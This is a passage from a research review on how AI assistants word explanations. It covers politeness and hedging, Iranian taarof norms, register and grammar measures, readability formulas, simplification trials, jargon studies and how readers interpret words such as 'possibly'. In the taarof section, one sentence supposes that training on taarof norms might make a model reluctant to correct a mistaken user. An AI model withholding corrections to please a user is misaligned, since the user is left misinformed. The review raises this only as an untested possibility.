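Zhao and Hawkins then asked 156 people in the US and UK to write what the speaker would say in four scenarios each, instead of choosing from a list of phrases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct each wrote one reply to every scenario, with instructions to be as brief as possible. People wrote half of the resulting 1,248 replies. Phrases like "wasn't terrible", which were so prominent in the multiple-choice task, appeared in only 35 of the 1,248.

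A separate group of 156 people judged pairs of replies. When one reply came from a model and the other from a person, they preferred the model's in 66% of trials. This figure ranged from 58% when the scenario gave no goal to 72% when the speaker's goal was to inform. The models were also good at fitting a reply to its purpose. In some trials, both replies came from models or both came from people, and only one was written for the stated goal. Judges picked that reply 75% of the time when models had written the pair and 66% of the time when people had.

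Zhao and Hawkins labelled each polite word or phrase in the replies using the strategies in Brown and Levinson's theory. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the first labels, which the researchers checked and corrected. People and models both relied mostly on positive politeness, such as compliments, and negative politeness, such as hedges. As the performances got better, people paid more compliments and used less negative politeness. The models also added compliments, but kept more of the hedging and indirectness. One person wrote that a poem worth two hearts out of three had merit and was "pretty good". A model's reply for the same speaker approved of most of the poem but added that "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places".

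The preference for the models' replies is compatible with the models' overuse of negative politeness. "Overuse" here means only that the models used it more often than the human participants did. Those participants were people online typing what someone might say to a fictional poet, and their replies were not a standard of quality. A model's reply could be better in some other way and be preferred despite an extra hedge.

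The replies that judges preferred and those they rejected had similar mixes of politeness strategies, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). A classifier could tell people's replies from models' 83% of the time, but could tell preferred replies from rejected ones only 54% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins say they cannot explain what the judges liked.

The overuse is also small. On a measure where 0 means two mixes of strategies are identical, people and models differed by 0.023, while replies to the worst and best performances differed by 0.286. The gap between people and models is about as large as the 0.026 difference between Claude's labels and the researchers' corrected labels for the same replies.

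The 66% should also be treated with caution because the judges were not the people receiving the feedback. They could see the hearts, so they already knew what the speaker thought. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that judges may have ignored this information and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. That can't fully explain the result, because in other trials the judges usually chose replies that matched the rating. But a real poet would see only the reply, and might take hedged praise to mean that the speaker's opinion of the poem was lower than it really was. Zhao and Hawkins raise this possibility, but they did not ask anyone to guess the rating from the reply.

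### Polite by the wrong culture's rules

The writers and judges in that experiment all lived in the US or UK. In Iran, conversation often follows taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people refuse offers before accepting them, insist on paying and play down compliments. A taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, and the passenger should insist on paying. Replying "That's very kind, thank you so much!" would be polite in many other countries but is a mistake under taarof.

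Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 role-play scenarios for *We Politely Insist* (2025) to test whether models know these rules. Taarof was appropriate in 70% of the scenarios and inappropriate in the rest. Native speakers reviewed the scenarios and the expected behaviour, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50.

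The five models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Dorna, a Persian adaptation of Llama) each responded as expected in at most 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof, but in 76% to 93% of those where directness was correct. On a shorter version of the test, native Persian speakers scored 81.8% where taarof was expected, people who had grown up with Persian as a heritage language scored 60.0%, and non-Iranians scored 42.3%, about the same as the models.

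A standard politeness measure would not have detected the problem. The researchers ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that rates how polite text is. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were culturally correct. For example, when a colleague offered to share lunch, the model replied, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The wording is courteous, but the model should have refused first. As Brown's review of politeness research suggests, wording alone cannot show whether a reply is polite.

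The models' initial scores seem to understate their knowledge of taarof. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 points and DeepSeek V3's from 36.6% to 68.6%. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6%, and further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5%, close to native speakers' level. However, some of the correct replies were based on the wrong reasons. Models playing a friend or colleague often assumed the character was male and refused a woman's offer on the grounds that men should pay or that women should have the seat.

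These results apply only loosely to assistants, because the models were playing guests, employees and friends, roles that assistants don't normally have. Iranian users might find it tiresome or absurd for software to perform taarof, but Gohari Sadr and colleagues did not ask them. Some of the norms also conflict with frankness. In one scenario a friend asks whether the sandwich is all right, and the researchers counted a reply calling it "a bit too plain" as a failure because it was too direct. Training a model to follow this norm in social settings could conceivably make it more reluctant to correct a mistaken user, though the researchers did not test for that.

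### Measuring register by counting grammar

Labelling politeness requires judgment about each phrase. Register is easier to measure automatically, with a method Douglas Biber published in 1988. In each of many texts, a program counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as past-tense verbs, questions and nouns formed from verbs. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then finds groups of features that tend to occur together. Stories, for instance, have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts have few of either. Biber interpreted each group by what its features do for the writer or speaker, and arrived at six dimensions.

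| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved (personal and interactive) | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation ("over there", "later") | Explicit about what it refers to |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech | Integrated, as in edited prose |

To score a text on a dimension, researchers measure how far the rate of each relevant feature is above or below the average for the reference texts, then add up the results. The first dimension matters most for assistants' explanations. The technical answer about antibiotics has many long words and adjectives before nouns ("viral infection", "antibacterial agents"), which count towards the informational end. The contraction "don't" in the plain answer counts towards the involved end. Both answers are too short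 to score, since the method needs texts of about 400 words to give stable results.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) applied Biber's features to six models in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, published in PNAS in 2025. They took many kinds of English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcasts and film scripts. They gave each model about the first 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained in their main collection.

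GPT-4o differed from the human authors most clearly in these features:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "He circles the ring, *dodging every punch*" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That antibiotics fail here* is well known" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
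| Phrasal coordination | "viruses and bacteria" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The trial was stopped" | About half |

Most of these features make prose denser and increase its use of nouns. GPT-4o also used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Hedging varied by developer. Both GPT-4o models used more downtoners (words such as "barely" and "nearly" that weaken what follows) than people did, while all the Llama models used fewer.

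The comparison between versions of Llama 3 suggests that the style comes from instruction tuning. The base models, which have learned only to continue text, used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions, which Meta had trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks, did not. Making the model larger did little to close the gap. Developers don't document instruction tuning in enough detail to identify the specific cause, which could be the raters' preferences or the choice of practice tasks, such as summarising.

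The tuned models also didn't change register as people do, and wrote dense prose even when continuing informal speech. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI?*, Reinhart explained that people adapt their writing and speech to the situation, while models write in a certain way and don't necessarily adapt.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied a similar method to 16 models and found less uniform results. Most models shifted English texts towards the informational end of the first dimension and the explicit end of the third. But continuations by the base version of Llama 3.1 405B differed from the human ones only about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. Most models also handled narrative well.

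Instructions also had a large effect. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short prompt. Some of an assistant's recognisable manner may therefore come from such instructions, which a developer can change without retraining the model. The models matched human style much less closely in Czech, where the best of them, Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from it as the worst models were in English.

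A text to continue gives the model a sample of the register to copy. Users seldom provide one, so Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, described the situation instead and left the model to work out how to write. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on five registers: spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and BBC news. They represented each text by its 67 features and calculated the distance between the human and model collections as

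MMD² = average similarity between two human texts + average similarity between two model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

The result is close to zero if the two collections are alike. Two samples of human writing were almost always within 0.0025 of each other, and every model was outside that range in every register. Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only a little. As in the earlier studies, the models used longer words than people and, with few exceptions, more nominalizations and participial clauses. They differed from people far more in conversation than in how-to articles, and all seven were less involved than people talking to each other.

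This last result is ambiguous for assistants. The human benchmark was recorded talk between people who mostly knew each other, and the models were asked to generate such talk. Someone asking an assistant about antibiotics wants something more like a how-to article, and the models came closer to human writing in that genre. No established register quite fits an assistant, so it is unclear what rate of nominalizations would be right.

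*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news writing by two generations of models and finds that the instruction-tuned models of 2025 wrote longer sentences with less varied grammar and vocabulary, while human news writing stayed stable. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that when models paraphrased scientific texts, they made the syntax more complex, with more negations and adverbial clauses ("although the sample was small"), and often removed references.

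### Harder grammar in recent models

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that psychologists of language have linked to slow or effortful reading, which Biber's features were not chosen to predict. These include long distances between words that belong together grammatically, stacks of three or more nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), verbs improvised from nouns ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living one ("this asymmetry bites"). They also counted object relative clauses that omit "that", as in "the house the contractors built".

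The study covered chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models: four of Anthropic's Claude 5 series, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. All nine used unusual word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. In chat, most also put more distance between grammatically linked words and used more stacked nouns and shortened relative clauses. The human comparison for chat was film and television subtitles, which are scripted and have to be easy to follow, so the differences in chat may be exaggerated.

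A second comparison avoids that problem. Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changed the wording but kept the meaning roughly constant. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so the models could apparently have expressed the same content more simply. Machine translation tends to shift any text towards common phrasing, but the older Llama models' text changed much less under the same treatment, which suggests that this tendency is not the whole explanation.

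Advanced models differ in how much they show these features. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, although only eight of the differences were distinguishable from statistical noise. Clark and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and no person has to understand the wording. To show that this is possible, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to leave out the optional "that", and also did so in constructions it had not been trained on, such as "sure (that)". The effect extended to only one of four types of less closely related constructions. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but it does not show that this happened to Claude or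 GPT.

### From frequency to effect

Clark and colleagues come closest to linking grammar to reading difficulty, but they did not have anyone read the models' text. They infer the difficulty from earlier experiments on other sentences, where the results varied with the wording. Object relative clauses, for example, are easier to read when they are of a familiar kind or when one of the nouns is inanimate. Readers may also get used to a style they see every day.

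The size of a difference from human writing doesn't show how much it matters to readers. A reader may hardly notice participial clauses at five times the usual rate, but give up on an answer because of one unfamiliar term. Resembling human writing is also a doubtful goal for an explanation, since a model that matched academic prose perfectly would produce explanations just as hard for a layperson to read.

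Counts also don't show where a feature occurs. Each "probably" adds one to the total, whether it qualifies the user's uncertain diagnosis or the settled fact about antibiotics.

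## Experiments on vocabulary level and understanding

Readability formulas turn counts of words and syllables into an estimate of how hard a text is to read. Researchers often apply them to AI explanations, because a program can score thousands of answers without recruiting any readers. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

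grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about 11.1, the level of a 16-year-old. One that averages 10 words and 1.3 syllables scores 3.9 + 15.34 − 15.59, or about 3.7, the level of a nine-year-old. Shorter sentences account for 3.9 of the 7.4-grade difference, and shorter words for the other 3.5.

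The formula uses length to estimate difficulty, so it misjudges text when short words are obscure or long ones are familiar. The scores below are more extreme than a whole passage would get because they are for single sentences.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The scan found a cyst in the pons." | 8 | 1.00 | −0.7 |
| "The scan found a cyst in the brainstem." | 8 | 1.13 | 0.8 |
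| "Antibiotics don't work on germs." | 5 | 1.80 | 7.6 |
| "Antibiotics don't work on viruses." | 5 | 2.20 | 12.3 |

Few people outside medicine have heard of the pons, a part of the brainstem, but its name has only one syllable, so the more familiar word gets a harder score. Using "germs" makes the claim about antibiotics false but lowers the grade by almost five years. Training a model to lower its score would reward both the obscure word and the false claim. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change any of the scores.

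### How well the scores match human judgment

Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, compared 15 traditional readability measures and six model-based ones with difficulty labels in five collections of English texts. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation similar to Spearman's. The table shows the size of this correlation for the Flesch grade, a simple count of difficult words, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an AI model they asked to sort the texts into elementary, high-school and graduate level.

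| Texts | Flesch grade | Difficult words | Llama 3.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Human-curated answers to "why" questions | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| School science explanations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The Flesch grade did worst on the scientific summaries, where technical terms matter most. Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons people gave for their ratings of 90 of GPT-4's answers, and wording was the most common reason. People also often mentioned things the Flesch formula doesn't count, citing examples and analogies when they judged an answer elementary and the level at which schools teach the topic when they judged it harder.

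These correlations don't show how well any measure predicts understanding, because some of the labels record people's opinions of difficulty and others record the level the author was writing for.

Readers can also prefer text that readability formulas rate as harder. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared journalists' fact-checks of false health claims with ones written by three older models (GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B). The models' articles scored as harder to read. But when 99 people compared pairs of similar length, without knowing that AI had written any of them, about 62% preferred the models' articles, including for clear and understandable language. Readers also praised their focus and structure. An article can seem clear and still leave readers with the wrong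 idea, so asking them questions about it is a stronger test of understanding.

### Google's trial of simplified texts

The largest such test is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Google had Gemini 1.5 Flash simplify 31 difficult passages, then tested 4,563 people on the originals or the simplified versions. The passages came from biomedical papers in PubMed and from texts on biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computer science. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old.

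The researchers wanted to simplify text without losing any information. They had found that changes in Flesch-Kincaid scores poorly matched people's ratings of ease, so they used one Gemini model to rate readability and another to check for lost, added or distorted claims. A third model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for simplifying to improve the combined score. They stopped after 824 rounds, when the improvements had levelled off.

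Each participant read passages from one subject and answered two five-option multiple-choice questions about each passage. The researchers excluded anyone with a background in that subject. They randomly assigned the rest to the original text, the simplified text or both, and to answering with or without the text in view. They had written the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so they could not favour points that the model expressed well.

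With the text in view, simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain of 3.9 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3. It varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |

The researchers list no gain for biology or for literature and philosophy. Simplification tended to help most on the questions that readers of the original had found hardest, many of which were about the biomedical papers. When participants had to answer from memory, accuracy fell by up to about nine points for both versions, but the simplified text still had an overall advantage of about four points.

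With simplified text, participants also rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale and were 0.24 points more confident in their answers. Confidence rose even in biology and in literature and philosophy. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

The overall gain is modest. Guessing would have produced 20% correct answers, and readers of the simplified texts still got more than half of the questions wrong. Part of the reason may be that the participants were doing paid surveys and had no wish to understand a lease or a paper about the liver. Someone who asks an assistant for an explanation is probably more motivated. They could gain more from simplification, or they could gain less because they might have worked through the original anyway.

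### Whether simplifying lost meaning

Guidroz and colleagues used a model to check that the simplified texts were faithful to the originals. On some questions, however, readers of the simplified version did worse, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or whether the model had distorted the passage.

Simplification distorted a claim in the passage with the largest gain, where correct answers to one question rose by 38 points. The passage describes a disease that combines lung scarring with emphysema. The original calls it "increasingly recognized", but the simplified text says it is "becoming more common". These claims differ because doctors can get better at recognising a disease while the number of cases stays the same. The question was about what happens to patients' lungs, so the error didn't affect anyone's score. A simplified text can therefore improve test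 results and still mislead readers about something the test doesn't cover.

The same passage suggests why simplification helped. The model split long sentences and kept terms such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis", but immediately explained them as damage to the air sacs and scarring of the lung tissue. This lengthened the passage from 90 words to 115. The trial compared whole texts, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from easier words, shorter sentences or added explanations.

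### Matching the level to the reader

In Google's trial, everyone who read a simplified passage got the same version, but an assistant can adjust its answer to the person asking, for example by using what they say about themselves. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write what a doctor would say to a patient newly diagnosed with a condition such as obesity or pancreatic cancer. They varied the patient's age, sex, region and education in the instructions.

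Both models wrote at a higher grade level for more educated patients. Claude's average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 6.8 for patients with a high-school education or less to 12.1 for those with a medical degree, and GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Across five readability measures, the models typically wrote at a grade 9 to 13 level, while public health guidance commonly recommends grades 6 to 8. Some of the excess may come from words such as "pancreatic" that a patient will have to learn anyway.

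Adjusting an explanation to a person's education makes sense only if education indicates what they know. An accountant with a university degree may know less about the pancreas than a school-leaver whose mother had pancreatitis. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 also rated their own and each other's speeches lower for emotional warmth when the speeches were for patients with medical degrees. A doctor who receives a cancer diagnosis may want technical detail but still need sympathy.

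An assistant can also watch for confusion during the conversation. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025), people spent up to 15 minutes learning from Llama 3.1 70B about sleep, black holes or the board game Quarto. In half of the conversations, the model had a basic instruction to explain the topic. In the rest, it had a longer instruction to check what the person understood and adapt to it.

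The researchers then measured how explanations from the model with the longer instruction changed after someone signalled confusion. They used the Gunning Fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of words of three or more syllables. On average, the explanations became 15.0% less complex for sleep and 13.8% less complex for black holes, but 37.8% more complex for Quarto.

The Quarto result is weak evidence. Only 14 conversations contained a signal of confusion that the researchers could use, and the published averages are consistent only if two of those were about Quarto. The results also varied widely within each topic. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a worse reply, because someone confused about a rule may need a worked example, which can involve long sentences.

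The comparison of the two instructions is more informative because it uses all 277 participants. People rated the model with the longer instruction as more responsive to them (4.1 against 3.7 out of 5), but they did not understand the material better on average. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, against 75.1% with the basic instruction. Neither this difference nor the small difference in their ability to apply what they had learned was significant. The averages may hide some variation, since the longer instruction led to more very high scores and more low ones.

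### Letting the reader choose

An assistant could let users choose how complex its explanations are instead of guessing. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly researchers in science and engineering, a slider with five levels of complexity. Participants used it to explore unfamiliar topics, with answers from GPT-5 mini. Thirteen appreciated the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. Thirteen complained that an ordinary chat was inconsistent, sometimes giving too much jargon or information and sometimes too little.

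Panigrahi and August then tested whether models could answer 98 scientific questions at five distinct levels, written for a college student, a PhD student at each of two stages, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Their measure of jargon was the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar words. They measured information as the number of separate facts, and length in characters. The table shows how often each measure rose at all four steps from one level to the next.

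| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The models reliably wrote more for more expert readers, but often did not use more technical vocabulary. They did best at the first step, from college student to junior PhD student, where they used more jargon for 88% to 100% of the questions. At the last step, GPT-5.1 did so for only 28%. Widening the range of readers to run from a child to an expert raised Claude's best result for jargon from 46% to 80%.

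Five versions in random order would pass this test on a single measure less than 1% of the time, so 46% is far better than chance. It is also unclear whether the last step should add jargon, since postdoctoral and senior researchers in the same field know much the same terms. The results matter more for a slider, where users expect each step to make a difference, than for someone who asks for a plainer answer. Newer models may do better.

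### Needless long words

Psychologists studied how readers react to difficult wording in human writing long before AI assistants existed. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) begins with a survey of 110 Stanford students, 86% of whom admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The paper's experiments suggest that such language has the opposite effect.

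In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students read an extract from an application for graduate study and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus, where a suitable one existed. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the average was 0.67 for the original, −0.17 for the version with a third of these words replaced, and −2.1 for the version with all of them replaced.

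Replacing words using a thesaurus can make prose clumsy as well as difficult, so the second experiment compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Readers rated the author as more intelligent after reading the simpler translation, whether they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 out of 7) or not (4.7 against 4.0). In the third experiment, replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones raised its author's rating from 4.26 to 4.80, even though the substitutions could have made the simpler version clumsy.

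The statistical evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer's paper suggests. It reports the overall differences in the first two experiments as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The results all point in the same direction, and the correlation between complexity and rejection in the first experiment was significant, but the samples were small and consisted of students at one university.

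Oppenheimer attributes these results to fluency, the ease with which people process what they read. On this account, readers who struggle with a text judge its author more harshly because of the effort. In a fourth experiment, even a hard-to-read font lowered the author's rating. Oppenheimer did not test what readers had learned. The long words were also deliberately unnecessary, so the results don't apply to technical terms that have no exact everyday equivalent.

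### Jargon and definitions

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) asked 650 US adults to read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the other half read plainer wording. Half of each group could also see a definition of an underlined term by moving the mouse over it.

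Readers of the jargon found the paragraphs harder to process, rating them 4.57 against 5.27 on a seven-point scale where higher means easier. Having definitions available made no significant difference. People who found the text harder also resisted it more. For example, they were more likely to agree that the messages were not credible or, in a sign of reactance, that the messages had tried to pressure them to think a certain way. They in turn saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. However, the researchers measured these responses in a single survey, so they cannot be sure that one caused the next.

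A second paper on the same participants, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, reports that jargon also made people identify less with the science community, which lowered their interest and their sense of understanding. In Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), lead researcher Hillary Shulman says specialised words signal to readers "that they don't belong". In politeness theory's terms, jargon can threaten a reader's positive face even when the text contains no criticism.

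Shulman concludes that defining terms doesn't undo the damage done by using them. That goes beyond the evidence, because these readers had to look for the definitions, and the published results don't separate readers who did from those who ignored them. The experiment also measured how readers felt about the text, not how well they understood it. In Google's trial, the definitions were part of the sentence, and the passages that contained them produced large gains in correct answers. An assistant that explains a term as it uses it comes closer to what Google tested.

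### What a plain substitute loses

The plain versions in the jargon experiments did not always give the same information as the technical ones. For example, the technical paragraph about surgical robots mentioned "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version said that a program made the robot's movements "more precise and less shaky". Motion scaling means that the instruments move a smaller distance than the surgeon's hand, so "more precise" describes the benefit but not how the robot achieves it.

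Suppose an assistant has to explain this to a patient. Here are four possible wordings, with their Flesch-Kincaid grades:

| Wording | Grade | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot uses motion scaling." | 7.6 | The name only |
| "The robot makes the surgeon's movements more precise." | 5.2 | The benefit only |
| "The robot uses motion scaling, which means that its instruments move a smaller distance than the surgeon's hand does." | 9.2 | The name and the mechanism |
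| "The robot's instruments move a smaller distance than the surgeon's hand does." | 6.8 | The mechanism only |

To test understanding, a researcher could ask how far an instrument moves if the surgeon's hand moves five centimetres and the robot divides every movement by five. A patient who had read either of the last two wordings could work out that the answer is one centimetre, but one who had read only that the movements are "more precise" would have to guess. The formula scores that vague version best and the most informative one worst.

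The loss of precision comes from the vague paraphrase, since the last wording is plain and still accurate. But the last wording leaves out the term, which would help a patient who wants to search for more information or ask the surgeon a question. A patient who is just curious may not need it. The version with the definition has 19 words, compared with 5 for the version with only the term, so a paragraph with ten such definitions would be tiring to read even if each was clear.

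### Overconfidence after easy texts

Simplifying a text could lead readers to think its subject is simple too. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. In their experiments, laypeople who read simplified science were more inclined to accept its claims and to trust their own judgment of them. Fradera (2017), writing about one of these studies in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, explains that easily processed information can leave people feeling "on top of that topic". Such readers may see less reason to consult an expert, which is a problem if the text has left out complications an expert would raise.

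The easiness effect may not be robust. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, had 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon, then asked how far they agreed with it, how sure they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon did not make readers agree more, feel surer or want an expert's advice less. It also didn't lower the author's perceived expertise, and it made the author seem more honest and better intentioned. The study was a conceptual replication that used different materials from the original studies, so the effect could still occur with other texts or greater simplification.

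Jargon can also create a false sense of understanding. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, such as the claim that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can result in light. Adding jargon, such as a phrase about colliding "charged leptons", made people more satisfied with these explanations, although they did not find them more comprehensible. Invented technical words also raised satisfaction, so readers were not learning anything from the terms. Apparently they assumed that the jargon filled the gap they had noticed. When an explanation was already complete, adding jargon did not make it more satisfying, and replacing plain text with jargon made it less so.

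Cruz and Lombrozo also found that people became less impressed by circular explanations with jargon after trying to answer a follow-up question or explain the phenomenon themselves. An assistant could therefore ask the user a question after an explanation, although some users would find that tedious or too much like school.

The evidence on whether easy AI explanations cause overconfidence is indirect. Google's trial found that simplified texts raised readers' confidence, even in subject areas where the researchers reported no gain in accuracy. But it measured confidence and accuracy on different scales, so the published averages cannot show whether the texts made readers overconfident or corrected earlier underconfidence. A better test would give people right and wrong AI answers in easy and technical wording, and check whether the easy wording made them accept more of the wrong ones.

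*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) comes closer to that question. It describes a finding that longer, more elaborate AI explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. This is relevant because simplifying often adds words, as it did in the lung passage. The review also cites cases where explanations improved people's judgment by showing how the model's reasoning differed from their own. Wordiness alone may therefore be a bigger risk than explanation in general.

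### Novices, experts and condescension

How much an explanation helps depends on what the reader already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged an AI's solutions to problems and rated how familiar each problem was. People who could not solve a problem judged the solution more accurately when they also saw a summary of the AI's reasoning, its full reasoning, or an explanation designed to show both sides. People who knew the answer immediately did best when they saw only the solution. They could check it themselves, so an explanation gave them more to read and may have misled them. The study varied the amount of explanation, not the vocabulary, but defining a familiar term is likely to be just as useless to an expert.

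Most of the other experiments provide little evidence about experts, because Google excluded people with relevant training and the jargon studies recruited the general public. Their results support plainer wording for people outside a field, especially when the original is full of technical terms, as in the biomedical papers. For specialists, technical terms are often the shortest and most exact wording, and Shulman agrees that jargon is appropriate for scientific audiences.

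None of these experiments directly measured whether readers felt talked down to, a common complaint about deployed assistants. The closest evidence is Fick and colleagues' finding that avoiding jargon made the author seem better intentioned, so plain vocabulary alone doesn't seem to offend lay readers. Readers are more likely to feel talked down to when an assistant explains things they obviously know, like telling a nurse what a virus is, or uses a tone suited to a child.

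Users can solve part of this problem by asking for a different level. In the slider study, seven of the 16 participants typed their preferred level into the ordinary chat, four of them before seeing the slider. But these were mostly researchers, who are used to judging what they don't know. A novice who has just read an easy answer and feels sure of it has little reason to ask for the complications it left out.

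## Experiments on how readers take words such as "possibly"

When an accountant tells a client "You've possibly made a mistake here", the client has to judge whether "possibly" expresses doubt or tact. Experiments with human speakers suggest that listeners judge a hedged statement more likely to be true when they take the hedge as tact. Readers may interpret hedges from AI differently.

### Measuring what "possibly" means

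A researcher could ask people to translate "possibly" into a single percentage, but the word is vague, and one number would hide that. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, used a more detailed method. Participants considered ten percentages in turn, from 10% to 100%, and rated how well each one matched what the speaker might have had in mind. The ratings form a curve, known as the word's membership function. Here are invented ratings from one reader, on a scale of 1 to 10:

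| Probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The peak is the percentage with the highest rating, or the average of the percentages that tie for it, so this reader's peak is 55%. Researchers can then compare the typical peak for the same word in different sentences.

The participants were 112 students at Leeds University Business School. Each read eight statements containing either "possibly" or "probably". Four were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland. The other four threatened the listener's face because they were criticisms or impositions, such as telling the listener to pay for the cinema tickets.

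| Word | Median peak in neutral statements | Median peak in criticisms and impositions |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" | 55% | 74% |
| "Probably" | 66% | 85% |

A "possibly" that softened a criticism therefore implied a higher probability than a "probably" in a neutral forecast. Bonnefon and Villejoubert had expected the curves for criticisms and impositions to keep rising to 100%, as they would if listeners ignored the hedge completely, but neither did. They also acknowledge that every face-threatening statement began with "You" or "Your" and no neutral one did, so part of the difference could arise because those statements were about the listener.

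### Insomnia and deafness

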